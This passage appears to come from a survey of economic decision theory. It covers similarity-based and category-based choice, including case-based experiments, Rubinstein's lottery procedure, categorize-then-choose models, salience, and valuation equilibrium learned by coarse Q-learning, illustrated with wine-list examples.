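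Selling prices rose with the relevant evidence when the boards were independent (p = 0.049) or identical (p < 0.001), but showed no trend when the boards were opposite (p = 0.58). With opposite boards, the median price was lower after two wins on a participant's own board and none on the other than after no wins on their own board and two on the other. Both the case-based rule and the correct calculation imply a higher price in the first situation.

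Participants also rated their chance of winning on a ten-point scale, but were not paid for accuracy. These ratings moved in the correct direction in all three treatments, although the statistical evidence was weaker for independent boards (p = 0.084) than for identical (p = 0.048) or opposite ones (p = 0.030). Participants with opposite boards therefore understood what the evidence meant but did not use it when setting a price. The researchers suspect that combining negative correlation with a pricing task was too demanding.

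The researchers call their results weak evidence against case-based decision theory. The evidence is even weaker because, after each draw in the treatment with identical boards, the screen also showed whether the box with the same number on the other board was a winner. If participants stored that message as another case, the case-based rule would predict the same prices as correct reasoning.

Radoc's later experiment, in *Colour-coded decisions*, made the two options identical except in colour. The 176 participants saw five draws for blue tickets and five for yellow ones, all from the same bingo cage. It contained £20 and £0 balls in unknown proportions, and an assistant returned each ball after drawing it. A coloured light on the cage made each round look blue or yellow without affecting the chance of winning. Each participant then stated selling prices for one ticket.

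The average price rose from £3.83 for participants who had seen no wins to £6.69 for those who had seen three, broadly as correct reasoning predicts. Colour also affected prices, but in the opposite direction to the one Radoc derived from the case-based rule. Tickets of the colour with fewer past wins averaged £5.77, and tickets of the colour with more wins averaged £4.66 (p = 0.033). This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an unlucky run makes a win more likely. The effect was significant only when yellow had won more often, so Radoc suspects that participants also perceived the two colours differently.

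Radoc assumed that people would treat rounds of the same colour as similar and rounds of different colours as dissimilar. If people ignored colour instead, the case-based rule would also predict prices that rise with the total number of wins. The rule could explain the higher price of the less successful colour only if a past blue round counted more for a yellow ticket than a past yellow round did. Such a similarity function is implausible, so this part of the result is hard to reconcile with the rule.

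Some people seem to choose by past cases even when they could calculate the odds. Filko cites a 2005 experiment in which Charness and Levin had participants draw from one of two urns and then choose an urn for a second draw. In the most relevant treatment, the odds favored switching to the right urn after a win from the left one and staying after a loss. The case-based rule recommends the opposite if a win is above the aspiration level and a loss is below it. About half of the participants followed the case-based pattern.

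The task may explain the difference. Charness and Levin's participants won or lost themselves and could then repeat or abandon their choice. In the board and ticket experiments, participants watched demonstrations and named a price. The original rule gives little guidance about these prices because each one is an untried act.

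## Comparing available options by similarity or category

Similarity and categories can also affect a choice without any memory of past results. Someone comparing two lotteries may notice that the chances of winning are nearly equal and look only at the prizes. A traveller with a long list of restaurants may narrow it to one cuisine. Models of such choices compare or group only the options currently available.

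### Ignoring a small difference

Rubinstein (1988), in *Similarity and decision-making under risk*, describes a procedure for choosing between two lotteries, each of which pays a single prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. It has three steps:

1. If one lottery has both the larger prize and the higher probability, the person chooses it.
2. If the lotteries are similar in one dimension and clearly different in the other, she chooses the one that is better where they differ.
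3. If neither step settles the matter, she decides in some other way, which the procedure leaves open.

Suppose she regards two probabilities as similar if they differ by at most 0.05, and two prizes as similar if the larger is at most 20% above the smaller. She first chooses between €3,000 for sure and €4,000 with probability 0.8. The larger prize is 33% above the smaller and the probabilities differ by 0.2, so neither the prizes nor the probabilities are similar, and she goes on to step 3. She then chooses between €3,000 with probability 0.25 and €4,000 with probability 0.2. These probabilities are similar but the prizes are not, so under step 2 she chooses the chance of €4,000.

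Most people choose a sure €3,000 over an 80% chance of €4,000, but choose a 20% chance of €4,000 over a 25% chance of €3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so someone who takes the sure €3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance of €3,000 in the second choice. This pattern is called the common-ratio form of the Allais paradox because the two probabilities have the same ratio in both choices.

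The explanation depends on judging the similarity of probabilities by their difference. The ratio of 1 to 0.8 is the same as that of 0.25 to 0.2, so step 2 would treat the two choices alike if similarity were judged by ratio. The procedure also seems to explain only half of the paradox, since step 3 could favour either lottery in the first choice.

### Whether a utility function fits

In fact, step 3 has very little freedom if the person's choices are transitive, meaning that whenever she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. With the same thresholds as before, the first two steps settle each of these comparisons:

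- €3,000 for sure beats €3,600 with probability 0.94, because only the probabilities clearly differ.
- €3,600 with probability 0.94 beats €4,320 with probability 0.88, for the same reason.
- €4,320 with probability 0.88 beats €4,000 with probability 0.8, because it is better in both dimensions.

By transitivity, she must prefer the sure €3,000 to €4,000 with probability 0.8, even though the first two steps do not directly determine her choice between them. If she always took the larger prize at step 3, her preferences would form a cycle.

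Rubinstein generalises this argument in *Modeling Procedural Decision Making*, a chapter of a later book. For a lottery that pays €3,000 with probability 0.5, the largest similar prize is €3,600 and the lowest similar probability is 0.45. The decision maker prefers a prize slightly above €3,600 with probability 0.45 to this lottery, but she prefers this lottery to €3,600 with a probability slightly below 0.45. If her preferences are continuous, she must therefore be indifferent between the original lottery and €3,600 with probability 0.45. Repeating this reasoning gives €4,320 with probability 0.4, then further points on the same indifference curve. Her preferences can vary only between these points. If two preferences agree with the first two steps and one ranks lottery A above lottery B, the other ranks A above some lottery that is similar to B in both prize and probability.

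Rubinstein also proves that if no positive prize or probability is similar to zero, some utility function of the form g(p)u(x), where p is the probability and x the prize, fits the first two steps. In the example, the formula x × 1.2^(20p) works except for very small probabilities, which count as similar to zero under the 0.05 threshold. It reproduces the paradox because it values the sure €3,000 above the alternative in the first choice (about 115,000 versus 74,000) but values the €3,000 gamble below the alternative in the second (7,465 versus 8,294).

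Expected utility is the special case in which g(p) = p, and it is consistent with the procedure only if similarity between probabilities depends on their ratio. The Allais paradox is therefore compatible with utility theory but not with expected utility theory. Rubinstein doubts that people who use the procedure are maximising a utility function, because their choices at step 3 would have to match an almost unique preference that the other steps had already fixed. The product form also depends on the possibly wrong assumption that people judge whether two prizes are similar without regard to the probabilities.

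The procedure has been easier to extend than to test. Leland's *Generalized Similarity Judgments* (1994) modifies it to cover more kinds of choices between two options, and uses it to explain why people sometimes choose intransitively, pick a lottery that is worse in every respect, or change their minds when the same options are described differently. It can explain this range of behavior partly because it leaves open what counts as similar.

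In *The Effects of Similarity on Choice and Decision Effort*, Buschena (1994) measured effort by how long people took to make risky choices. Decision times varied with features of the lotteries that reflect the effort and benefits of choosing carefully, as a model of optimal effort predicted. This is consistent with people simplifying when a careful comparison isn't worth the effort, but it doesn't show that they simplify in the way Rubinstein proposed.

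The procedure also applies to dated payments, with delay in place of probability. Someone may find delays of 51 and 52 weeks similar and take the larger payment, yet see a clear difference between today and next week and take the earlier payment. Economists usually explain this impatience by hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Rubinstein (2003), in *Economics and Psychology*, reports experiments that reject hyperbolic discounting as easily as earlier evidence rejected a constant discount rate, and argues that similarity explains the results better.

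### Eliminating whole categories

With more than two options, a person can save effort by discarding several at once. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *Categorize Then Choose*, model someone who first eliminates whole categories and then picks the option she prefers among those left. Under each elimination rule, she ignores category S if every member of both S and another category, R, is available. The two categories must not overlap and must together contain at least three options, so no rule can decide a choice between just two options.

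For example, suppose a traveller ignores the Mexican restaurant El Sol whenever both Italian restaurants, Da Marco and Da Lina, are on the list:

| Available restaurants | Choice |
|---|---|
| Da Marco, Da Lina | Da Marco |
| Da Marco, El Sol | El Sol |
| Da Lina, El Sol | El Sol |
| All three | Da Marco |

A person chooses El Sol over each of the other two restaurants, but not when all three are available. Someone who maximised a single preference could not choose this way. The model also allows cycles, in which a person chooses x over y, y over w and w over x. She can still choose x from all three if x and y together eliminate w.

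Some reversals remain impossible. Suppose a diner chooses salmon over steak tartare when they are the only options, and also chooses salmon from a long menu that includes tartare. Then she cannot choose tartare from a shorter menu made up of dishes from the long one, including salmon. Since she prefers salmon to tartare, she could choose tartare from the shorter menu only if some category had eliminated salmon. But both categories involved would also be on the long menu, so salmon would be eliminated there too. Manzini and Mariotti call this condition Weak WARP, because it weakens the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which rules out all such reversals. They also prove the converse, that any choices satisfying Weak WARP could have come from some set of categories and some preference.

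The categories in this proof need not contain similar options. For each menu, the proof groups the chosen option with everything it beats in a direct comparison, and this group eliminates all the options that beat the chosen one. Such a group could consist of an Italian restaurant and a burger van. Choices that satisfy the condition are therefore weak evidence that people sort options by cuisine or any other natural feature.

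Manzini and Mariotti published the model in a journal in 2012, and the 2008 version also reports an experiment. The 102 paid participants chose among four plans for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. They chose from every menu of two or more plans, then did the same with a second set of four plans. Only 47% chose as if maximising a single preference, while 72% satisfied Weak WARP. Half of the participants at least once rejected a plan that they had chosen over each of the others on the menu in direct comparisons, but only 17% made cyclical choices.

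A weaker condition is bound to fit more people. Of the 20,736 possible patterns of choice from four options, 9,024 satisfy Weak WARP and only 24 come from a strict ranking. Someone choosing at random would satisfy Weak WARP in both sets about 19% of the time. Manzini and Mariotti allow for this by subtracting the share of possible patterns that a model permits from the share of participants it fits. Their model still does slightly better, scoring 0.53 against 0.47 for a single preference.

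Real choices also vary from one occasion to the next, which this model does not allow. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) develops a model of random choice with categories, and shows that such choices could come from a population of people who each choose consistently in two steps and all classify the options the same way.

### Categories that change the trade-off

In *Categorize Then Choose*, a category can remove an option but does not affect how much the person likes the options that remain. In *Choice with Endogenous Categorization*, Ellis and Masatlioglu (2021) instead keep every option available and let its category affect its value. A reference point, such as what a person owns or expects, determines which category each option belongs to. Each category has its own utility function, which adds up the values of an option's attributes. Changing the reference point can move an option to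 a different category, but it cannot change how the person ranks two options within the same category.

Several well-known models fit this description. In a simple form of loss aversion, the categories depend on which attributes are gains and which are losses relative to the reference point, and losses get extra weight. In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's (2013) salience theory, the category is the attribute that stands out most, which gets the extra weight.

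Ellis and Masatlioglu illustrate salience with a regular customer at a wine bar. She would choose a French Syrah at $8 over an Australian Shiraz at $2, and water at $2 over the Syrah at $10, but she would also choose the Shiraz at $10 over water at $8. If the weights she gave quality and price never changed, the first two choices would rule out the third. The first would mean that she values the Syrah's quality advantage over the Shiraz more than the difference between paying $8 and $2. The second would mean that she values the Syrah's quality advantage over water less than the difference between paying $10 and $2. She would then value the Shiraz's quality advantage over water less than the difference between paying $10 and $8, so she would choose the water.

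With the numbers Ellis and Masatlioglu suggest, her reference point is a price of $9 and a quality of 6. An attribute stands out more when the difference between its value and the reference value, divided by their sum, is larger. For the Shiraz at $2, this ratio is 7/11 = 0.64 for price and 0.9/12.9 = 0.07 for quality, so price stands out. The attribute that stands out gets a weight of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4.

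| Drink and price | Quality | What stands out | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrah, $8 | 8 | quality | 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.60 |
| Shiraz, $2 | 6.9 | price | 0.4 × 6.9 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.56 |
| Water, $2 | 5.1 | price | 0.4 × 5.1 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.84 |
| Syrah, $10 | 8 | quality | 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.80 |
| Shiraz, $10 | 6.9 | quality | 0.6 × 6.9 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.14 |
| Water, $8 | 5.1 | quality | 0.6 × 5.1 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.14 |

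All three choices follow without any change in the reference point. The low prices make her attend to price, while at $8 or $10 she attends to quality.

The model excludes theories in which the reference point gradually changes the trade-off within a category, such as the general form of Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 theory of loss aversion. Loss aversion and salience share a formal structure. Ellis and Masatlioglu suggest that categorisation may underlie both, but the shared structure does not show that they have the same psychological cause.

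### Recovering the categories from choices

An observer who sees only the traveller's choices can recover her preference from her choices between pairs of restaurants, where no elimination rule applies. But he can't be sure of her categories, because she would make the same choices if Da Marco alone eliminated a category consisting of Da Lina and El Sol. That rule also applies only when all three restaurants are available, and it leaves only Da Marco. More choices among these restaurants would not help, because the table already covers every menu.

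The observer cannot even be sure that the traveller uses categories. Manzini and Mariotti point out that a rival model by Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni allows exactly the same patterns of choice. In that model, people choose the option they like best among those they can justify to themselves. Which model is right matters for judging what is good for her. Both imply that she prefers El Sol to Da Marco, so taking Da Lina off the list makes her better off, because she then goes to El Sol. In the rival model, this preference follows because she chose Da Marco from the full list, so she can justify it even when El Sol is available. But only the category model implies that she also prefers El Sol to Da Lina. In the rival model, she may have chosen El Sol over Da Lina only because she could not justify Da Lina, which she never chose when El Sol was available.

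Categories are easier to identify when they change the trade-off between attributes. At the wine bar, one more unit of quality is worth $1.50 to the customer when quality stands out (0.6/0.4) but about $0.67 when price does (0.4/0.6). An observer can offer her slightly better or worse versions of a drink at slightly different prices, see which she considers equally good, and infer the category from the rate at which she trades quality for money. Ellis and Masatlioglu prove that this method identifies a category uniquely if its trade-offs differ from those of every other category at every possible option.

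This method requires knowing the reference point. If the observer does not know it, he needs a theory of how it depends on the menu. In the salience model, he can still recover the categories if, for example, the reference point is the average of the available options.

Sometimes the trade-offs are the same in every category but the level of utility differs. In one model of status quo bias, a fixed psychological penalty lowers a person's utility when she gives up what she has, unless the alternative is clearly better. An alternative's value therefore drops suddenly when a small change makes it no longer clearly better, and these drops show where the boundary between the categories lies.

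If neither the trade-offs nor the levels differ between categories, choices cannot reveal the categories. Ellis and Masatlioglu give an example in which an option's two attributes sum to t. In the first category, utility is t. In the second, it is t when t is at most 1 and 2t − 1 above that. An option with t = 1.5 is worth 1.5 in one category and 2 in the other, so a jump in value shows where the boundary lies. An option with t = 0.8 is worth 0.8 in both, so choices cannot show which category it belongs to. The observer would then need other evidence, such as reaction times or answers to hypothetical questions.

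## Learning one value for a whole category

In the category models so far, the person already knew how much she liked each option. She can also use categories to learn this. For example, a diner who orders wine by region may remember only how Bordeaux has usually turned out. Her regions are similarity classes, and each wine belongs to exactly one. She keeps a single payoff estimate for each class, called the class's valuation.

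The parent who kept one average for student nannies and another for agency nannies had two such valuations, but they summarised five past hires. The diner keeps choosing, so her valuations affect what she orders next, and the results change her valuations.

### Valuing every move separately

Jehiel and Samet started with a model without categories in *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (2000; journal version 2005). A player repeatedly plays a game with several successive moves. She assigns a number to each of her own moves, chooses the available move with the highest number, and revises the numbers after each play. She does not need to know the other players' payoffs, or even how many players there are.

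If a player can only win or lose, a crude revision rule is enough. After each play of the game, she sets the value of every move she made to her payoff, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. If some strategy guarantees her a win, then from some point on she always wins.

With more than two payoffs, this revision can fail. Suppose she is the only player. Moving right ends the game with a payoff of 2, while moving left leads to a second choice between 10 and −10. If she goes left and picks −10, she values left at −10 and takes the 2 from then on. Experimenting occasionally doesn't solve the problem. If she picks the lower-valued move 5% of the time, a single −10 makes her avoid left until she next tries it as an experiment, and she spends half her time avoiding the better move.

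Averaging solves this problem. If a move's value is the average of all payoffs that followed it, left is worth about 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, well above 2. A player's maxmin payoff is the most she can guarantee whatever the others do. Jehiel and Samet prove that a player who averages and experiments rarely enough earns at least close to that amount in the long run. If all players learn this way and the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, they end up playing it except when they experiment. In such an equilibrium, every move is the best one given how play would continue.

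These results require the player to encounter the same move many times. In chess, nearly every position after the first few moves is new, so a player who valued each move separately would learn almost nothing. Jehiel and Samet therefore proposed grouping similar moves.

### Valuation equilibrium

Jehiel and Samet (2007), in *Valuation equilibrium*, divide each player's moves into similarity classes and ask which valuations are consistent with the behaviour they lead to. For a single decision maker, let p(ω) be the probability of menu ω, which lists the available classes. Let σ(s|ω) be the probability that she chooses class s from that menu, and π(s, ω) the average payoff she gets from s there. Her valuations v and choice probabilities σ are a valuation equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

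1. On every menu, she chooses only classes with the highest valuation among those available.
2. For every class s that she sometimes chooses,

v(s) = Σ p(ω) σ(s|ω) π(s, ω) / Σ p(ω) σ(s|ω),

where both sums run over the menus that include s. The denominator is the overall probability that she chooses s. Each menu's payoff counts in proportion to how often she chooses s from it, so the valuation is the average payoff that her own choices produce.

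An example from Jehiel and Satpathy (2024), in *Learning to be Indifferent in Complex Decisions*, shows why she may have to mix, meaning that she chooses at random between classes. On a third of evenings the diner's wine list has both Bordeaux and Chianti, on a third only Bordeaux and on a third only Chianti. On the shared list, Bordeaux pays 2 and Chianti pays 1. On a list with one region, either wine pays 11/3, or about 3.67, perhaps because specialist restaurants choose better bottles. Her averages depend on how often she orders Bordeaux from the shared list:

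| Share of Bordeaux on the shared list | Average payoff of Bordeaux | Average payoff of Chianti |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| 1/3 | 3.25 | 2.60 |
| 2/3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.67 |

If she always orders Bordeaux from the shared list, Chianti has the higher average, and if she always orders Chianti, Bordeaux does, so neither habit is consistent with her valuations. Her choices match her valuations only when she orders Bordeaux two thirds of the time. She then values both regions at 3, although Bordeaux is better whenever she can choose between them.

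In expected utility theory, a person choosing alone never needs to randomise, because some single option is always at least as good as any mixture. The diner also chooses alone, but she has to randomise because she is looking for a consistent set of valuations rather than the highest payoff. Her problem resembles a game in this respect.

The second condition does not apply to a class that she never chooses. If every list had both regions, she could believe that Chianti was worthless and always order Bordeaux. This would be an equilibrium even if Chianti were the better wine. Similarly, the person who summed her past results could stay with act A and never learn that B was better.

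The first condition also lets her break ties differently on different lists. Suppose three lists are equally likely: Bordeaux and Chianti, Chianti and Rioja, and Rioja and Bordeaux. The first region on each list pays 1 and the second pays 0. If she picks the first with probability t on every list, each region's average payoff is t. The regions therefore tie, and every value of t between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium, including one in which she earns an average of 0.9 per evening and another in which she earns 0.1.

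*Existence of Valuation Equilibria When Equilibrium Strategies Cannot Differentiate Between Equal Ties* reduces this freedom by requiring the same behaviour wherever the best options are similar, and shows that an equilibrium still always exists. For example, if Bordeaux and Chianti tie for best on two lists that differ only in a less attractive third region, the diner must choose between them with the same probabilities on both lists.

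Jehiel and Samet also apply their concept to stopping games, in which players repeatedly decide whether to stop or continue. They put all the moves that continue the game into one class, so a player must assign the same value to continuing early and continuing late. The resulting behaviour resembles some biases that people show in experiments.

### The steps of coarse Q-learning

The 2007 paper presents valuation equilibrium as a result of learning but leaves open whether learning about classes leads there. Jehiel and Satpathy specify a learning process, which they first called coarse payoff-assessment learning and later coarse Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard method in which a learner keeps a running payoff estimate for each action. The coarse version keeps one for each class. Every round has five steps:

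1. Chance draws a menu of options, independently of earlier rounds.
2. The learner notes which classes the menu contains and chooses class s with probability e^(βv(s)) / Σ e^(βv(r)), where the sum runs over all classes r on the menu.
3. She picks one of the available options in that class at random, each with the same probability.
4. She observes its payoff, x.
5. She changes the valuation of the chosen class from v(s) to v(s) + (x − v(s)) / (κ + N + 1) and leaves the others as they are. N is the number of times she chose the class before, and κ is the weight of her initial valuation, expressed as a number of observations.

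The formula in step 2 is the logit rule, and β is her sensitivity to differences in valuation. If two classes have valuations of 3 and 2, she chooses the first with probability 50% when β = 0, 73% when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 5. Adding the same amount to every valuation does not change these probabilities. She always has some chance of choosing each available class, so she never stops learning about any of them.

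A diner who chooses a class of wine before choosing a bottle treats a list with two identical Chiantis the same as a list with one. If she instead applied the logit rule to individual bottles and valued them equally, adding a second Chianti to a list of one Chianti and one other wine would raise her chance of ordering Chianti from 1/2 to 2/3.

A menu with several options is also a singleton menu if all the options belong to one class. Jehiel and Satpathy describe a colour-blind shopper who groups different citrus fruits together. If a shop has only oranges and limes, he sees one kind of fruit and takes one at random.

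In step 5, the difference x − v(s) is the prediction error, the amount by which the payoff exceeded her valuation. She corrects the valuation by a fraction of the error that shrinks as observations accumulate. For example, suppose the diner starts with both valuations at 3, each with the weight of one observation, and that β = 1. Assume for simplicity that every wine pays exactly its average. Five evenings might go like this:

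| Wine list | Chance of Bordeaux | Order | Payoff | Valuation of Bordeaux | Valuation of Chianti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 50% | Bordeaux | 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| both | 38% | Chianti | 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Chianti only | 0% | Chianti | 3.67 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| both | 49% | Bordeaux | 2 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| Bordeaux only | 100% | Bordeaux | 3.67 | 2.67 | 2.56 |

The final valuation of Bordeaux is the plain average of the initial 3 and the payoffs 2, 2 and 3.67. Apart from including the initial value, this is the similarity-weighted average from case-based theory, with a similarity of 1 within a region and 0 between regions. The evening's wine list does not affect the weight.

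### How choices select the evidence

If the learner's valuations stayed at v for a long time, the average payoff she would observe from class s is

g(s, v) = Σ p(ω) σ(s|ω; v) π(s, ω) / Σ p(ω) σ(s|ω; v).

This is the formula from the second equilibrium condition, except that the choice probabilities now come from the logit rule and so depend on v. Each valuation tends to move toward g(s, v). At a steady state, every valuation equals the average it produces, v(s) = g(s, v). Jehiel and Satpathy call such a steady state a smooth valuation equilibrium.

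In the steady state with β = 1, the diner orders Bordeaux from the shared list 56% of the time and values Bordeaux at 3.07 and the other region at 2.85. With β = 20, she orders Bordeaux 65% of the time, and the valuations are 3.01 and 2.98. At this sensitivity, a difference of 0.03 makes her nearly twice as likely to order Bordeaux as the other region. As β grows, the steady state approaches the valuation equilibrium, in which she orders Bordeaux two thirds of the time and values both regions at 3.

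Jehiel and Satpathy prove that, as sensitivity grows, smooth equilibria can approach only valuation equilibria, but some valuation equilibria are not the limit of any smooth equilibria. In the example with three lists, the logit rule leads only to t = 1/2.

A class's average depends on the menus from which the learner chooses that class, and she chooses partly by comparing averages. If the diner values Bordeaux more highly, she orders it more often from shared lists, where its payoff is 2. She orders it as often as before from Bordeaux-only lists, where she has no other option. Her average for Bordeaux therefore falls, although the wines have not changed. Her average for Chianti rises because she drinks less of the Chianti whose payoff is only 1.

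Favouring a category can also raise its valuation. If wines on single-region lists were worth 0 to her, Bordeaux would average 0 if she never ordered it from the shared list and 1 if she always did, so ordering it there more often would raise its average. Whether the valuations settle, lock in or cycle depends on how these effects combine.

More experience does not remove the distortion, because each new evening comes from the same skewed selection. The diner could avoid it by keeping a separate valuation for each region on each kind of list. She would then learn that Bordeaux is worth 2 and Chianti 1 when both are available. With two regions, this takes four valuations instead of two. But with ten regions and every combination of them possible, it takes 5,120 instead of ten, and she would rarely update most of them.

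### When grouping does not distort the averages

Jehiel and Satpathy list four special cases in which the learner's valuations have no effect on the average payoffs she observes:

- Each class contains one option. The valuation is then that option's own average payoff, as in ordinary Q-learning.
- All options in a class have the same average payoff. It then makes no difference which of them she samples.
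- Every menu contains every class. The bottles may vary from list to list, but the diner always compares the same regions, so she orders Bordeaux with the same probability from every list. This probability cancels out of the formula for g, and the Bordeaux she drinks is a representative sample of the Bordeaux on offer.
- Sensitivity is zero. She then chooses among the available classes at random, whatever she thinks of them. In the example with two regions, the diner's valuations approach 3.11 for Bordeaux and 2.78 for Chianti.

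In all four cases, the valuations converge to fixed numbers from any starting point. Grouping may still leave her worse off. Even when every list has every region, she cannot tell a good Chianti from a bad one. If her sensitivity is zero, she does not use what she has learned.

### The learner as a mistaken Bayesian

A learner who updates by Bayes' rule would calculate the same running average if she held a particular false belief. Jehiel and Satpathy suppose she believes that each class has one fixed payoff distribution, the same on every menu and for every option in the class. She takes this distribution to be normal, with an unknown mean and a known variance. Her prior belief about the mean is also normal, centred on her initial valuation, with a variance equal to the payoff variance divided by κ. Her best estimate of the mean after every round then equals the valuation from step 5, even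 if the actual payoffs are not normal.

She mistakes systematic differences for noise. At the valuation equilibrium, 40% of the Bordeaux she drinks comes from shared lists, where its payoff averages 2, and 60% comes from Bordeaux-only lists, where it averages 3.67. She concludes that Bordeaux is worth 3 on average and that individual bottles vary. This is true across all her orders, but Bordeaux does not average 3 on either kind of list.

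The Bayesian reading explains how she updates but not why she chooses by the logit rule. A Bayesian who planned ahead would sometimes try a class to learn about it, while this learner considers only the current round. Jehiel and Satpathy show that the logit rule is optimal if she maximises her expected payoff minus a penalty for moving her choice probabilities away from an equal chance for every class. This penalty is lower when β is higher.

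She also becomes more certain with each order. If she takes the standard deviation of payoffs to be 1 and her initial valuation counts as one observation, the standard deviation of her belief about Bordeaux's mean payoff is 0.1 after 99 orders and 0.01 after 9,999. These figures depend only on how often she has ordered Bordeaux, so her confidence grows even in problems where her valuations never converge.

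## When category learning settles, locks in or cycles

A diner who keeps one average per wine region may end up with stable valuations, with a ranking that depends on her early luck, or with valuations that never stop moving. In the example with two regions, the outcome depends on how good the wine is when a list offers only one region. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2026) works through this example and then proves general results for any number of categories.

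### The wine example in full

The three kinds of wine list are still equally common, and on the shared list Bordeaux still has a payoff of 2 and Chianti a payoff of 1. On a single-region list, either wine now has a payoff of z instead of 11/3. Let q be the chance that the diner orders Bordeaux from the shared list.

In three typical evenings she sees each list once. She orders Bordeaux 1 + q times on average, for a total payoff of 2q + z, and Chianti 2 − q times, for a total of 1 − q + z. Her averages are therefore

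Bordeaux: (2q + z)/(1 + q)

Chianti: (1 − q + z)/(2 − q).

Suppose first that z = 0, so that wine from a single-region list is worth nothing to her:

| q | Average payoff of Bordeaux | Average payoff of Chianti |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.268 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If she always orders Bordeaux from the shared list, she values Bordeaux at 1 and Chianti at 0, so she keeps ordering Bordeaux. If she always orders Chianti, she values Bordeaux at 0 and Chianti at 1/2, so she keeps ordering Chianti, even though Bordeaux is better whenever she can choose. In both cases she goes on drinking both wines, because each is sometimes the only one on the list, so her lock-in doesn't come from never trying the alternative. When she favours Chianti, she misjudges Bordeaux because she drinks it almost only in places where it is bad.

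The averages are also equal at q = 2 − √3, or about 0.268, but this outcome is unstable. With a sensitivity of 20, Chianti is about 0.06 ahead in the corresponding steady state. If the gap between the valuations shifts by 0.01 in either direction, her orders change enough to shift the gap between the averages by about 0.06 in the same direction. The valuations follow the averages, so the disturbance grows.

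The diner can lock in to the worse wine only if her sensitivity is fairly high. In numerical solutions of the steady-state equations, Chianti can rank first only when sensitivity exceeds about 7.4. Below that level, she orders the lower-valued Bordeaux from shared lists often enough to discover that it is good there. At a sensitivity of 20, she orders it from about one shared list in 22,000, too rarely to affect its average.

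With z = 11/3, neither ranking can last, because the wine she neglects on shared lists ends up with the higher average. Each sensitivity has only one steady state, which approaches the tie described earlier, with both valuations at 3 and q at 2/3, as sensitivity grows. Here a disturbance dies out because it moves the averages the opposite way. With a sensitivity of 20, for example, a shift of 0.01 in favour of Bordeaux moves the gap between the averages by about 0.09 in favour of Chianti.

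The two formulas also cover the cases in between. Always ordering Bordeaux is consistent with the resulting averages if (2 + z)/2 is greater than z, that is, when z < 2. Always ordering Chianti is consistent if (1 + z)/2 is greater than z, that is, when z < 1.

| z | Averages if always Bordeaux (B, C) | Averages if always Chianti (B, C) | Outcome at high sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | either ranking |
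| 1.5 | 1.75 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.25 | Bordeaux on top |
| 11/3 | 2.83 and 3.67 | 3.67 and 2.33 | a tie, with Bordeaux 67% of the time |
| 10 | 6 and 10 | 10 and 5.5 | a tie, with Bordeaux 54% of the time |

When z is above 2, setting the averages equal gives q² + (2z − 4)q = z − 1. The solution for q falls from 1 towards 1/2 as z rises, so better wine on single-region lists brings her choice on the shared list closer to a coin toss. She reliably learns the right ranking only when z is between 1 and 2.

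### Why two categories always settle

A real learner faces random payoffs and menus, so Jehiel and Satpathy study the average movement of her valuations. After n observations of a category, the next one changes its valuation by only about 1/n of the prediction error, so the randomness nearly averages out over a long stretch. These shrinking steps also slow learning, so the valuations can move only about as far between the 1,000th and the 10,000th evening as between the 100th and the 1,000th.

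With two categories, this average movement always ends at a steady state, whatever the payoffs, menu probabilities and sensitivity. Consider a simplified version in which both valuations adjust at the same speed. The learner's choices depend only on the gap between her two valuations, and the current gap determines whether it will grow or shrink. The gap can't cycle, because it would have to rise through a value and later fall through the same value.

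In the full model, the learner revises her assessment of a category more slowly when she has more observations of it, so the speeds differ across categories. Jehiel and Satpathy therefore construct a quantity that rises, apart from an error that vanishes over time, until she reaches a steady state. The same proof covers more than two categories if each has the same average payoff in every menu that also contains another category. The learner's choices then affect a category's overall average only by changing the weight on occasions when it is the only category available. For almost all such problems, the result still holds if a category's average payoff differs slightly across those menus.

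If a problem has several stable steady states, learning has a positive probability of settling at each one, whatever the initial valuations. Someone who starts out convinced that Bordeaux is better could still end up valuing Chianti more, though the probability may be tiny. A bonus for exploring would not change the set of possible final states as long as it fades away.

### When feedback corrects itself

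With three or more categories, the outcome depends on which experiences a rival crowds out. When the diner comes to value Chianti more, she orders less Bordeaux from shared lists. If the Bordeaux she gives up was worse than her average Bordeaux, the average rises and Bordeaux recovers some of the lost ground. If it was better, the average falls and Bordeaux loses more. Jehiel and Satpathy express this as a covariance. When the valuation of a rival r rises slightly, the average of category s changes at the rate

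−β Cov(π(s, ω), σ(r|ω)).

As before, π(s, ω) is the average payoff of s on menu ω, σ(r|ω) is the chance of choosing r from that menu, and β is sensitivity. The covariance weights each menu by its share of the learner's experience with s.

For example, let q = 2/3. Then 40% of the Bordeaux the diner drinks comes from shared lists, where the chance of ordering Chianti is 1/3, and 60% comes from lists without Chianti. If z = 11/3, Bordeaux's payoff is lower on shared lists and the covariance is −0.13, so raising the valuation of Chianti raises Bordeaux's average payoff. If z = 0, Bordeaux's payoff is higher on shared lists and the covariance is 0.16, so raising the valuation of Chianti lowers Bordeaux's average payoff.

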